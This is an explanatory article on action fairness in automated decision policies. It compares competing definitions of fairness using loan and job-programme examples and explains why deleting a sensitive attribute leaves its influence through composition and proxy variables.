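# Action fairness in automated decision policies: what it requires, how it is achieved and where it fails

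## What is a decision policy, and why ask that its actions be fair?

A decision policy is a rule that turns what an organisation knows about a person into an action, such as approving or refusing a loan, or inviting an applicant to interview. Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies increasingly use computers to work out such rules from records of earlier cases. Action fairness requires, roughly, that the action the rule recommends does not depend on a characteristic such as gender or age.

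A young woman asks a lender for a student loan. The lender has her average grade and perhaps her income and credit history, which are the covariates X. Her gender is the sensitive attribute S, which the decision should not depend on. The lender takes an action A, which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The outcome Y comes later and is a number that measures how well things went.

Whoever designs the policy has to choose what Y measures. A bank might choose its profit on the loan, while a government that runs a student-loan scheme might choose the change in the student's salary. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for two outcomes, one that the decision maker wants to maximise, such as a company's revenue, and another for judging fairness, such as the customers' welfare.

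The policy, written π, is a function that gives the probability that the lender approves an applicant with characteristics X and S. A value of 1 means that every such applicant gets the loan, and a value of 0.3 means that three in ten, chosen at random, get it. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of the economic literature, doubts that many policymakers would accept such a lottery, but it does have a use, described below.

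### What a policy is worth

Comparing policies requires a score, and the usual score uses potential outcomes. Each applicant has two, Y(1) if the lender approves her loan and Y(0) if the lender refuses it. Only one of them ever occurs. If she gets the loan, we can observe her later salary but not what she would have earned without it.

The policy value is the average outcome to expect if the lender applied the policy to everyone:

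V(π) = E[π·Y(1) + (1−π)·Y(0)]

Here E stands for the average over all applicants. For each applicant, the formula adds the outcome with the loan, weighted by the chance of approval, to the outcome without the loan, weighted by the chance of refusal.

*Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) gives hypothetical figures for such a student loan. The outcome is the expected change in salary, where 1 means a rise, 0 no change and −1 a fall.

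| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Outcome with the loan | Outcome without the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, low grades | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Men, low grades | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Women, high grades | 10% | −1 | 1 |
| Men, high grades | 40% | 1 | 0 |

If the lender refuses everyone, the policy value is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. If it approves everyone, the value falls to 0.3, because the loan does harm in three of the four groups. If it approves only men with high grades, the value is 1.0. This is the unrestricted policy, the one with the highest value without a fairness requirement.

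Under that policy, a man and a woman with equally high grades get different answers only because of their gender. This can happen without anyone intending it, because V(π) has no term for who receives the loan. Maximising it will therefore split people by gender wherever a split raises the average. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from employment services. If women gain more from vocational training and men from computer courses, the maximising policy sends all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses. A decision maker who wants both groups to have access to both programmes may well call that unfair. The law may also forbid it, and people who regard a system's decisions as unfair may stop trusting the institution behind it.

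The unrestricted policy does not necessarily hurt the people it turns away. In the table, the loan would leave women with high grades worse off. A fairness requirement on actions concerns who gets access, not whether access benefits them.

### Learning a policy from past decisions

A real lender has no such table, only a file of past cases, each with the applicant's characteristics, the decision and the outcome. In 2004 the economist Charles Manski began the modern study of how to derive a policy from such data, working with data from experiments. In the simplest method that Opocher describes, the analyst divides people into groups, compares the average outcomes of those who did and did not receive the action, and recommends the action for the groups in which it did better. Narrower groups capture more of the differences between individuals, but each contains fewer cases to learn from.

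The general procedure, as Bian and colleagues set it out, has two steps. The analyst first finds a way to estimate the value of any candidate policy from the old records, and then searches a chosen set of policies for the one with the highest estimate. Frauen and colleagues list three standard ways of doing the estimation:

- The direct method fits a model of the average outcome for each kind of applicant, once with the loan and once without, and puts the fitted values into the formula for V(π).
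- Inverse propensity weighting uses the recorded outcomes themselves and gives more weight to rare decisions. Suppose loan officers used to approve women with high grades one time in four. To evaluate a policy that approves all of them, the analyst counts each approved woman four times, so that she also stands in for the three whom the officers refused.
- The doubly robust method starts from the direct estimate and corrects it with the weighted errors of the fitted model on the recorded cases.

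In *Efficient Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager (2017) proved a bound on the gap between the policy learned by the doubly robust approach and the best policy in the permitted set. Under suitable conditions, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes about four times as many. A larger, more flexible set of policies needs more records to achieve the same bound. To impose budget limits, simplicity or fairness requirements in their framework, one excludes the policies that break them from the permitted set and maximises over the rest.

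The trouble is that the records come from decisions people made under an earlier policy, perhaps an unwritten one, that may have been discriminatory. There is good experimental evidence that loan officers discriminate. In *Bad Taste*, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned loan requests to equal numbers of real male and female borrowers in Chile, who then took them to bank loan officers. The approval rate was 18% lower for the women, and the researchers attributed this mainly to officers who had shown a preference for male customers before the experiment.

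Discrimination can also occur without changing the approval rate. In *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and De Haas (2023) had 334 Turkish loan officers review real business loan applications, with the applicant's gender varied at random. The officers approved men and women equally often, but they were 26% more likely to ask for a guarantor when the same application came from a woman. This difference would not appear in records that listed only approvals and refusals.

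### What the records must satisfy

An analyst can recover the value of a new policy from the records even if past decisions were discriminatory, provided that three assumptions hold.

One assumption is that every kind of applicant sometimes received each action, so the past probability of approval lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every combination of characteristics. If officers refused loans to every woman with low grades, the file has no record of how such a woman fared with a loan, and any estimate a model produces for her is extrapolated from other people. Blatant discrimination violates this assumption more directly than the others.

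Another assumption is that no hidden factor affected both the action and the outcome. Suppose the officers also asked about family money at interview, preferred applicants with well-off parents and never recorded this. Those applicants might have earned more later anyway, so comparing approved with refused applicants would attribute the effect of the parents' money to the loan. If officers required family backing only from women, the error would differ between the sexes. Gender can itself be the hidden factor when it affected the old decisions and also affects the outcome, which is one reason the analyst needs it in the data. Bearth and colleagues therefore use the sensitive attributes to estimate outcomes but exclude them from the characteristics from which they learn the policy.

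The last assumption is that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the recorded action. The Turkish experiment suggests how this can fail. If "approved" covers loans both with and without a guarantor, A = 1 stands for two different actions, and women will have received the more burdensome one more often.

An analyst can check in the file whether each kind of applicant sometimes got each decision, but can't establish from it that no hidden factor affected both the decisions and the outcomes. Only random assignment rules out such factors by design. Unless they are ruled out, the data don't determine a single value for a policy. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) assumes a limit on how strong the hidden influence could be, then selects the policy whose value is highest in the worst case within that limit. The resulting policy is more cautious, and how cautious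 depends on the limit, which somebody has to choose.

### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

Much of the work on fairness in machine learning concerns predictions, such as whether a person will repay a loan. A policy determines what to do. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) calls the two tasks "learning to predict" and "learning to decide", and uses the example of a loan to distinguish them.

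In the student loan example, the outcome could instead be the bank's profit. In their set-up, the bank gains 1 − c if it lends and the borrower repays, loses c if the borrower defaults, and gets nothing if it refuses. If c is 0.8, a repaid loan earns the bank 0.2 and a default costs it 0.8. A program that sorts people into repayers and defaulters will correctly put an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying among the repayers, since she is more likely than not to repay. But lending to her loses the bank 0.05 on average (0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.05).

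When the outcome is the student's salary, the two tasks also differ because what matters is how much the loan changes that salary. In the table, the men with low grades have a good outcome only if they don't get the loan.

The choice of what to predict also matters. A program that learns to reproduce the officers' past approvals will also reproduce their preferences. Policy learning optimizes for outcomes, so it does not copy past refusals directly, but it is still affected by the gaps those refusals left in the data.

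Some economists conclude that one should train the predictive model for accuracy alone and consider fairness only when turning predictions into decisions. The case for this is strong when predictions are perfect, because the best policy is then a cut-off on the predicted chance of repayment, with a different cut-off for each group if fairness requires it. Kilbertus and colleagues object that the two stages are not separate in practice, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. Suppose an earlier cut-off excluded a group of students who would have repaid often enough. The data then contain no repayments from them, and a new rule that keeps refusing them can look as good as any other on the recorded cases. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a cut-off rule learned from such data can fall short of the best one. They propose giving applicants of every kind some chance of approval,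 which is the reason for using a lottery that policymakers may dislike.

### Where the term comes from

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, is a well-known fairness criterion for predictions. It requires the prediction to be independent of the sensitive attribute, so that a favourable prediction is equally common in every group. Kilbertus and colleagues applied it to decisions in 2019. Frauen and colleagues introduced the name "action fairness" in a 2023 paper, published in 2024 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They describe it as the equivalent of demographic parity for decision-making and pair it with value fairness, which concerns how the groups fare once the decisions have had their effects. Bearth and colleagues use the same definition and credit it to Frauen and colleagues. Bian and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different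 condition.

American law has older terms for related ideas. One is disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, where someone treats a person worse because of sex, race or another protected characteristic. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) gives the example of an employer who does not like women in the workplace and so hires a man.

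*What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) defines disparate impact as disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a seemingly neutral practice, whatever the intent. A lender that refused student loans to anyone with a gap in employment could be liable for disparate impact if the rule excluded many more women than men and the lender could not adequately justify it.

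Not every law allows claims of disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported in April that the US consumer finance regulator had issued a rule ending its use of the concept under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Computer scientists often use "disparate impact" for any departure from demographic parity, which is looser than the legal meaning because the law may still allow a lender to justify an unequal approval rate.

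## What exactly must be independent of the sensitive attribute?

If a lending policy is "independent of gender", that can mean that it ignores an applicant's gender, or that men and women get loans equally often. A policy can do either without the other, and researchers who use the term "action fairness" disagree about which one it requires.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a loan, and the only covariate is whether the applicant has a long, unbroken employment record. Of the men, 70% have one, and of the women 40%. The lender considers these rules:

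- Under the record rule, the lender approves everyone with such a record and nobody else.
- Under the lottery, every applicant has a 55% chance of approval, which comes to the same 1,100 loans in total as the record rule.
- Under the top-up rule, the lender approves everyone with a record, and also half of the women without one, picked at random.

| Rule | Chance with a record: men / women | Chance without a record: men / women | Approval rate: men / women |
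|---|---|---|---|
| Record rule | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 70% / 40% |
| Lottery | 55% / 55% | 55% / 55% | 55% / 55% |
| Top-up rule | 100% / 100% | 0% / 50% | 70% / 70% |

### Blindness: equal covariates, equal chances

A policy is blind if it does not take the sensitive attribute as an input, so that people with equal covariates have equal chances. Bian and colleagues write this as

π(a | s, x) = π(a | s′, x)

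for every action a, all covariates x and any two values s and s′ of the sensitive attribute. In their example, a university meets the condition if applicants with the same test score have the same chance of admission, whatever their gender. The record rule and the lottery are both blind. The top-up rule is not, because a woman without a record has a 50% chance and a man without one has none.

The moral case for blindness depends on how the lender could justify its decision to an individual applicant. Under the top-up rule, the lender can refuse a man and lend to a woman with the same record, and gender is the only reason it could give him for the difference. Anyone who thinks gender is never a reason to grant or refuse a loan will find that unacceptable, even if the rule has a good purpose.

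The weakness of blindness is that it ignores how the covariates came about. If some of the women have gaps in their employment because earlier employers dismissed them when they became pregnant, the record rule penalizes them again for those dismissals. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion may miss historical bias, or bias that the recorded covariates don't show.

They call this condition "equal opportunity", which is confusing, because the name already belonged to something else. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced it to machine learning in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), and *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) gives their definition as equal true positive rates. For a loan, this means that among the people who would repay, men and women get approved equally often:

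P(A = 1 | S = man, Y = 1) = P(A = 1 | S = woman, Y = 1)

where Y = 1 stands for repayment. To see the difference, suppose that 600 of the men and 600 of the women would repay, but that 540 of these men and only 360 of these women have a long employment record. The record rule then reaches 90% of the men who would repay and 60% of the women. It is blind, so it passes the test of Bian and colleagues, but it fails the 2016 test by a wide margin. The lender could bring the women up to 90% by also approving three in four of those without a record, and the policy would then no longer be blind.

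The 2016 condition also differs from requiring equal approval rates, because it lets approvals differ between men and women to the extent that the numbers who would repay differ. It is harder to apply to a decision policy than to predictions, since the lender's file doesn't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Equal action rates: equal shares of approvals

Bearth and colleagues put the requirement on the action itself. Their definition says that the action the policy assigns must be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. When the action is simply yes or no, this amounts to equal action rates:

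P(A = 1 | S = man) = P(A = 1 | S = woman)

This definition allows the policy to use S. Bearth and colleagues derive a policy for assigning unemployed people to programmes, and its interpretable version has a separate decision tree for each group, with different thresholds. Two people with equal covariates can therefore get different programmes because they belong to different groups. By this definition the top-up rule is fair and the record rule is not, which is the opposite of the result under blindness.

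Independence also means that an outsider can learn nothing about the sensitive attribute from the decision alone. Strack and Yang (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Signals*, study information that leaves the probability of every protected fact unchanged. In the example, someone who knows only that a person applied should put the chance that the applicant is a man at 50%. Under the record rule, learning that the application succeeded raises this to 64%, because 700 of the 1,100 successful applicants are men. Under the lottery and the top-up rule, it stays at 50%.

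The moral case for equal action rates is that every group should have the same chance of getting something beneficial, such as a loan or a training course. On this view, a lender should not let differences in employment records decide who gets a loan when those differences may themselves come from unequal treatment. Bearth and colleagues consider the criterion most relevant when the action works in the same direction for every group, even if it helps some more than others. In their example of vocational training and computer courses, a policy with equal action rates would give women and men similar shares of the places in each.

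Equal shares make sense only if both groups have a use for the thing being shared. The same paper gives a counterexample: suppose a job centre gives natives and foreigners equal shares of the places on a course that teaches only the local language. The natives already speak it, so they gain nothing from attending and stay unemployed for longer.

Equal action rates also don't guarantee fair treatment for any particular woman. A lender could equalize the rates by approving men based on their records and choosing the same share of women at random.

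Equal approval rates may not protect every group one would want to protect. Suppose a lender approves all white women and all non-white men, and refuses everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, men and women have equal approval rates, and so do white and non-white applicants, yet non-white women never get a loan. To rule this out, the sensitive attribute S has to stand for the combination of gender and race. Bearth and colleagues allow for several sensitive attributes in this way.

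### Requiring both

Frauen and colleagues, who coined the term, give the most demanding definition. They call a policy action-fair if π is not a function of S and π(X) is independent of S. The policy must be blind to gender, and the chances of approval it produces must also be unrelated to gender.

Their explanations in words are looser than their formal definition. They write that people with different sensitive attributes but otherwise equal characteristics should receive the same decision, and give the example of a woman and a man with the same academic subject who have the same chance of a student loan. This requires only blindness, which the record rule satisfies. But the record rule fails the formal definition because it gives men better chances than women. Whether a reader concludes that this lender discriminates therefore depends on whether they rely on the words or the formula.

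The student loan example in their paper does not show the discrepancy. Half of the women and half of the men have high grades, so approving everyone with high grades is blind and also gives both sexes a 50% approval rate.

The combined requirement is very restrictive when a covariate is unevenly distributed between the groups. Let p be the chance of approval with a long employment record and q the chance without one. A blind policy gives men an approval rate of 0.7p + 0.3q and women a rate of 0.4p + 0.6q. These are equal only if p = q, so the lender has to ignore the record. With a single covariate of this kind, every policy that meets the requirement of Frauen and colleagues approves everyone with the same probability, which may be 0 or 1.

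With more covariates, a policy has more room to vary its actions while keeping them independent of the sensitive attribute. Frauen and colleagues simulate lending data with one covariate that is unrelated to gender, such as a credit score, and another that is related to it, such as income. A policy can use the credit score freely, but how much information it can still use from income depends on how the designer trains it.

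If a policy meets both requirements, no refused man can point to a woman with the same record who was approved, and women as a group can't complain of a lower approval rate. But to meet both, the lender has to give up information, some of which may have helped predict who would benefit from a loan.

### Equal rates do not mean equal chances

The definitions also differ for randomized policies. Bearth and colleagues require the action to be independent of S, while Frauen and colleagues impose the stronger condition that π(X), the probability of the action, be independent of S.

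Suppose all the female applicants have middling grades, while half of the male applicants have high grades and half have low ones. The lender approves everyone with high grades, nobody with low grades and, by lottery, half of those with middling grades. This policy is blind, and the approval rate is 50% for both men and women. But every woman has a 50% chance of approval, while every man has a chance of either 100% or 0%. Anyone who learned an applicant's chance of approval would know the applicant's gender.

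As *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) explains, a system can achieve equal rates of positive predictions by making proper predictions for one group and random ones for the other. A lender could likewise assess men carefully and approve women at random at the same rate. A woman who would make good use of the loan would then be less likely to get it than a similar man, and comparing approval rates would not reveal this.

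The stronger condition, that π(X) is independent of S, also matters if staff later change how they use the probabilities. If they dropped the lottery in the example with grades and approved everyone whose chance was above 60%, half of the men and none of the women would get loans. Under the stronger condition, approval rates would be equal at any cut-off. When a policy involves no lottery, every chance is 0 or 1, so the two conditions are equivalent.

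### Independence among comparable applicants

Many people would accept some difference in approval rates if it came from something a lender has good reason to consider, and a weaker version of the requirement allows this. In the working version of their paper, Strack and Yang (2023) let decisions depend on protected characteristics through what they call "materially relevant characteristics". In their example, a bank may not base its decisions on race but may use credit history, even though credit history may be correlated with race.

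If L stands for the relevant characteristics, the condition is

P(A = 1 | S = man, L = l) = P(A = 1 | S = woman, L = l)

for every value l. Suppose the lender counts the employment record as relevant. The record rule then passes, since men and women with a record all get the loan and men and women without one all get refused. The lender could also use an applicant's postcode without listing it as relevant, but only in such a way that men and women with the same kind of record still had equal approval rates.

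L, the list of covariates, determines how strict the condition is. The condition requires equal action rates if L is empty and blindness if L contains every covariate. Most of the disagreement over which of these to require can therefore be restated as a disagreement about which covariates belong in L.

However, moving from one list to another doesn't simply loosen or tighten the requirement because, as *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) points out, independence within each category does not imply independence overall, or vice versa. The record rule approves men and women with equal records at the same rate, but their overall approval rates differ. The top-up rule has equal overall rates, but among applicants without a record it approves half of the women and none of the men.

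The moral case for the conditional version is that fairness means treating comparable people alike, and that people are comparable only if they are alike in what matters to the decision. Someone still has to decide what matters. Strack and Yang propose a procedure for regulating algorithms that begins with listing the relevant characteristics, and they suggest credit history or employment status. Their mathematics takes this list as given, so it can't determine what belongs on it. In the example, including employment is enough to make a gap of 30 percentage points acceptable.

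A poorly chosen list of relevant variables can make the requirement ineffective. *Principal Fairness* warns that a conditional criterion can permit discrimination against the group it should protect if the listed variables are good proxies for the protected attribute, meaning they carry a lot of information about it. For example, a lender that listed "has never taken maternity leave" as relevant could refuse every woman who had taken it and still comply.

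### What if the applicant had been a man?

Unlike the conditions so far, counterfactual fairness depends on why men and women have different records. It requires that a woman's chance of approval be the same as it would have been if she had been a man, including any changes this would have made to her record.

This is Bian and colleagues' second version of action fairness. In their example, an applicant called Nancy scores 59 on an admission test but would have scored 50 if she had been male, because of the effects of gender on her life. The university is counterfactually fair to her if a woman with 59 and a man with 50 have the same chance of admission. A pass mark of 55 for everyone is blind to gender but not counterfactually fair, because it admits Nancy and would have rejected her as a man. If gender changes everyone's score by the same nine points, the university could be counterfactually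 fair by setting a pass mark of 55 for women and 46 for men.

The moral argument for this requirement is that nobody should gain or lose from how their gender has affected their record. Blindness to gender does less, because it only prevents the university from adding a new disadvantage to the existing ones. Unlike equal action rates, the requirement also protects individuals.

The difficulty is that nobody has ever seen Nancy's other score. To estimate it, Bian and colleagues assume that each covariate is the sum of an average for the person's group, θ(S), and a personal deviation that averages zero in each group. The counterfactual covariates are then

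x − θ(s) + θ(s′)

If women average 62 on the test and men 53, Nancy's score of 59 is three points below the women's average, so the formula places her three points below the men's average, at 50. A policy satisfies the condition if it uses only how far above or below their own group's average people score. If these deviations also have the same distribution among men and women, the policy gives both groups the same distribution of chances, and therefore equal action rates. But if men's scores are more spread out, a cut-off ten points above each group's average will admit a larger share of men than of women.

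This assumption is strong because it treats the whole difference between the group averages as an effect of gender and shifts everyone by the same amount. It makes no sense for a yes-or-no covariate. If the employment record is coded as 1 or 0 and averages 0.7 for men and 0.4 for women, a woman with a record would have had a record of 1.3 as a man.

Suppose that, in the example, the gap in records is entirely an effect of gender, and that no woman would have lost her record by being a man. Then 300 of the 600 women without a record would have had one as men. Counterfactual fairness would require a lender who approves men on their records to approve exactly these 300 women as well. The top-up rule also lends to 300 women without a record, but it picks them at random because no file shows which of them would have had one.

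### Permitted and forbidden paths

Counterfactual fairness requires cancelling every effect of gender on a person's record. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, let the decision maker cancel some effects and leave others. They draw causes as arrows in a diagram, where a path is a chain of arrows from the sensitive attribute to the decision. A decision is fair if the sensitive attribute does not influence it along any path the decision maker has forbidden.

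Their main example is a hotline for reports of child abuse, where staff decide after each call whether to send a caseworker. They regard a direct effect of race on this decision as clearly impermissible, since it would make one group more likely to come under surveillance, all else equal. But race may also be associated with behaviour that predicts abuse and that staff ought to consider. An effect of race through such behaviour may be permissible.

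The direct effect is the change in the average decision when the sensitive attribute changes but the intermediate characteristics stay as they would have been without the change. It is written E[A(s, M(s′))] − E[A(s′)], where M stands for the intermediate characteristics, here the employment record. For the loan example, assume again that gender causes the whole gap in records. The first term is then how often the lender would approve the men's records, 70% of which are long and unbroken, if they belonged to women.

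- Under the record rule the answer is 70%, the same as for men, so the direct effect is zero. The entire gap of 30 points comes through the employment record.
- Under the top-up rule the answer is 85% (0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50%), so being a woman has a direct effect of plus 15 points. Women's weaker records then take away 15 points, which is why the two rates come out equal.

Equal action rates therefore allow a direct advantage to offset an indirect disadvantage. Forbidding the direct path rules out this offset, so the top-up rule fails. Whether the record rule also fails depends on whether the path through employment is permitted. Someone might permit that path if they think women's employment gaps reflect free choices, but not if they think the gaps reflect discrimination by employers.

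The moral case for this approach is that it focuses debate on the actual disagreement, which is about the influences an applicant should have to answer for. However, the direct effect is an average, so it could be zero even if the policy treats individuals differently because of their gender, for example by favouring women with long records and disfavouring women without them.

Nabi and colleagues assume that the causal diagram is known and that the data suffice to calculate the effect along each path of interest. They expect that deciding which paths to forbid will require input from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the general public.

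They tried the method on records of 5,278 Black and white defendants with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to help decide whom to detain before trial. They treated a high score as a decision to detain, and allowed race to affect that decision only through prior convictions. The data contained no measure of how good a decision was, so they made one up, which included a number for how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain someone. For most values of that number, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in detention compared with the unrestricted policy, but did not close it. They note that also restricting the path through prior convictions would have narrowed the gap further. People who believe that biased policing inflates Black defendants' conviction records have reason to want that restriction, but the data alone can't show whether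 they are right.

Frauen and colleagues decide against using path-based methods because exact knowledge of the causal structure is rare in practice. Bearth and colleagues also prefer a definition that can be checked against observed data. They accept that it addresses only the unfairness visible in the data, not its causes.

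## Why does removing the attribute not remove its influence?

A lender that wants a fair policy will probably start by deleting gender from its file. The policy is then blind to gender, but gender can still affect its decisions in two ways. First, if men and women differ in their covariates, a rule that uses those covariates can approve them at different rates (composition). Second, if an analyst fits a model without gender, the model can shift the weight gender would have had onto covariates that correlate with it (substitution).

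### Composition

The approval rate of a blind policy in a group is the average of its approval probabilities over the people in that group:

P(A = 1 | S = s) = Σ π(x) · P(X = x | S = s)

The sum runs over all possible covariates x. The probability π(x) is the same for men and women, but the shares P(X = x | S = s) differ. In the earlier example, 70% of men and 40% of women have a long employment record, so every ten percentage points that a long record adds to an applicant's chance of approval adds three points to the gap between men and women.

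A manager who writes the rule by hand, with no thought of gender, produces the same gap as a computer that learns it from data. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, calls covariates such as income "biased world" inputs. The lender may measure income accurately, but if women earn less because employers discriminate, using income carries that disadvantage into credit decisions.

A more refined model can widen the gap. Gillis compared a simple regression on four variables with a machine-learning model on more than forty, using Boston mortgage applications to which she had added simulated defaults. The machine-learning model predicted a wider range of risks for the borrowers. If men and women differ in the covariates, this wider range can turn small differences between them into larger ones.

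### Substitution

Suppose the outcome follows the equation

Y = βX + γS + ε

where S is 1 for men and 0 for women, and ε is an error unrelated to X and S. The number γ is the difference in outcome between a man and a woman with the same X. An analyst who has all three columns can estimate β and γ by regression. An analyst who has deleted S can only regress Y on X, and the slope of that regression is cov(X, Y) / var(X). Putting the equation for Y into this expression gives

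slope = β + γ · cov(X, S) / var(X)

The second term, γ cov(X, S)/var(X), is the weight X gains from its correlation with gender when gender is left out. With β = 1, γ = 2, cov(X, S) = 0.25 and var(X) = 1, the slope on X is 1.5, which is 50% more than its own effect, β.

If half of the applicants are men, a covariance of 0.25 between gender and X means men's X is one point higher on average. A model that includes gender then predicts an outcome three points higher for the average man than for the average woman, with one point due to X and two due to gender. Deleting gender halves the predicted gap to 1.5 points. One point of this gap is composition, since X really is worth that much, and the remaining half point is substitution, because X partly stands in for gender.

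The extra weight also distorts comparisons within each gender. If two women differ by one point in X, their expected outcomes also differ by one point, but the model predicts a difference of 1.5. The model gives applicants with a low X, including men, worse scores than it should because a low X is more typical of women.

A deleted attribute can also influence a policy that the analyst learns without it. Among people with the same covariates x, the best blind policy depends on the action's average effect, which weights the effects for men and women by their shares at x. Take the job centre where women gain more from vocational training and men from computer courses. Suppose it deletes gender but keeps previous occupation, and nine in ten former care assistants are women. If the gains are of similar size, the policy will send all former care assistants to vocational training, including the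 men.

Substitution can also create a gap where none existed. If γ is −1 instead of 2, men do worse than women with the same X. The average man and the average woman then have equal outcomes, because men's higher X exactly offsets this difference. But the blind regression has a slope of 0.75 and predicts that the average man will do 0.75 points better than the average woman.

In an example from Gillis, a lender wants to know applicants' ability but only observes whether they went to college. Ability is equally common among white and minority applicants, but colleges discriminate against minorities, so a minority applicant without a degree is more able on average than a white one. In her simulation, a model without race predicted more defaults for minority applicants, while a model with race predicted similar risks for the two groups. She calls this "biased measurement" because the covariate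 measures the same quality differently in the two groups.

### Many weak proxies

A lender might respond by deleting the proxies as well. Sharma (2026), who works at the American lender Upstart, writes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that institutions often review variables one at a time for high correlations with a protected characteristic and keep green, yellow and red lists of them. This catches obvious proxies but misses weak ones that are informative together.

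Suppose a file contains many yes-or-no covariates, each "yes" for 60% of men and 40% of women. Each has a correlation of only 0.2 with gender, and a guess based on one of them is right 60% of the time. If the covariates are otherwise unrelated, a majority vote over 25 of them is right about 85% of the time, and over 101 of them about 98%. Real covariates overlap, so each one adds less information, but a lender may have hundreds of them.

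Two covariates can together determine gender even when neither is informative about it alone. Suppose every man has either a savings account or a credit card but not both, every woman has both or neither, and all four combinations are equally common. Then half of the men and half of the women have a savings account, and the same is true of credit cards. But anyone who knows whether a person has each of the two can infer that person's gender without error.

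A single variable can also be a strong proxy for some people even when its correlation with the attribute is low. If 2% of women and no men have a maternity payment on their bank statement, the correlation with gender is only about 0.1, but everyone with such a payment is a woman. Sharma therefore proposes testing the most revealing value or range of values of each variable, and adjusting the threshold to the size of the group. The threshold depends on group size because evidence that multiplies the odds of membership by 19 raises the probability from 50% to 95% for a group that makes up half of the applicants, but only from 3% to 37% for a group that makes up 3%. This test is better than a correlation, but it still examines one variable at a time, so it would miss the accounts and cards.

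An analyst can test how much the covariates jointly reveal about the sensitive attribute by training a model to predict it from all of them. The model's performance is usually measured by the AUC. If the attribute is gender, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

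How well other variables predict a protected attribute varies widely between datasets. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) predicted gender from 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card records with an AUC of at most 0.65. Models that included age and marital status did better than those limited to financial variables such as the credit limit and past bills. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports AUCs above 0.9 for gender in Adult, a widely used American census dataset, but below 0.7 in two other datasets. In the Boston mortgage data, which date from before 1996, Gillis predicted whether applicants were older or younger than the local median with an AUC of 0.84, and their marital status with an AUC of 0.90.

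A high AUC shows only that a policy could use the attribute indirectly. In the regression example, there is no substitution if γ is zero, however well X predicts gender. Navya and colleagues interpret their result as evidence of hidden discrimination, but their credit models gave men and women nearly equal rates of favourable predictions. Their AUC of 0.65 is also modest and hardly supports their statement that models can reconstruct gender "with high fidelity".

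Whether more data makes the problem worse depends on why the attribute predicts the outcome. Gillis distinguishes two cases. If race predicts default only because it correlates with wealth, which the lender has not recorded, then recording wealth removes the reason to infer race. But age may directly affect a borrower's future income, in which case more data makes age easier to infer, until a model without age predicts much the same as a model with it.

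### Separating a variable's own value from what it takes over

In the simplest case, a covariate has no predictive value of its own. Sharma cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which a variable is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its association with the protected group. In the regression example, this means β = 0. The blind regression still gives X a weight of 0.5, so X appears useful. Once the analyst adds gender back, the weight of X drops to zero, and few people would defend keeping such a variable.

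Most disputed variables are useful in their own right and also correlate with the attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who note that criteria relevant to a sensible decision may also be reliable proxies for the attribute. Income, for example, affects whether people can repay a loan and also differs between men and women.

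*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method that keeps such variables but removes the extra weight they gain when the attribute is left out. The analyst first fits a model that includes S. To score an applicant, the analyst holds the applicant's covariates fixed, computes the prediction for every value of S, and averages these predictions, weighting each by that group's share of the population. In the regression example with γ = 2, each applicant's score becomes X + 1, because the average of 2S is 1.

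| Model | Weight on X | Predicted gap between average man and average woman |
|---|---|---|
| Gender included | 1 | 3 |
| Gender deleted | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gender averaged out | 1 | 1 |

The final scores are blind to gender, but the analyst needs gender data to compute them. The method removes substitution but not composition, so it does not generally produce equal approval rates.

Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, points out that when a covariate works differently in different groups and one group is small, the averaged prediction mostly follows the majority's pattern. In American mortgage data from 2018, lenders refused Hispanic and Latino applicants more often overall. Among applicants whose debt payments exceeded 80% of their income, however, they refused 75% of Hispanic and Latino applicants and 80% of the others. Tenev suggests that minority applicants with high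 debts may make up for them with steadier jobs, which the data do not record. The averaged prediction would largely leave out such a difference and could lead to refusing someone whom the full model rates as creditworthy.

Pope and Sydnor's method keeps whatever predictive value a covariate has apart from the attribute. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) also ask how the covariate came to differ between the groups. They let the designer label some variables as "resolving", meaning the designer accepts the attribute's influence on them. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments. Someone who regards the choice of department as resolving will not object to the resulting gap.

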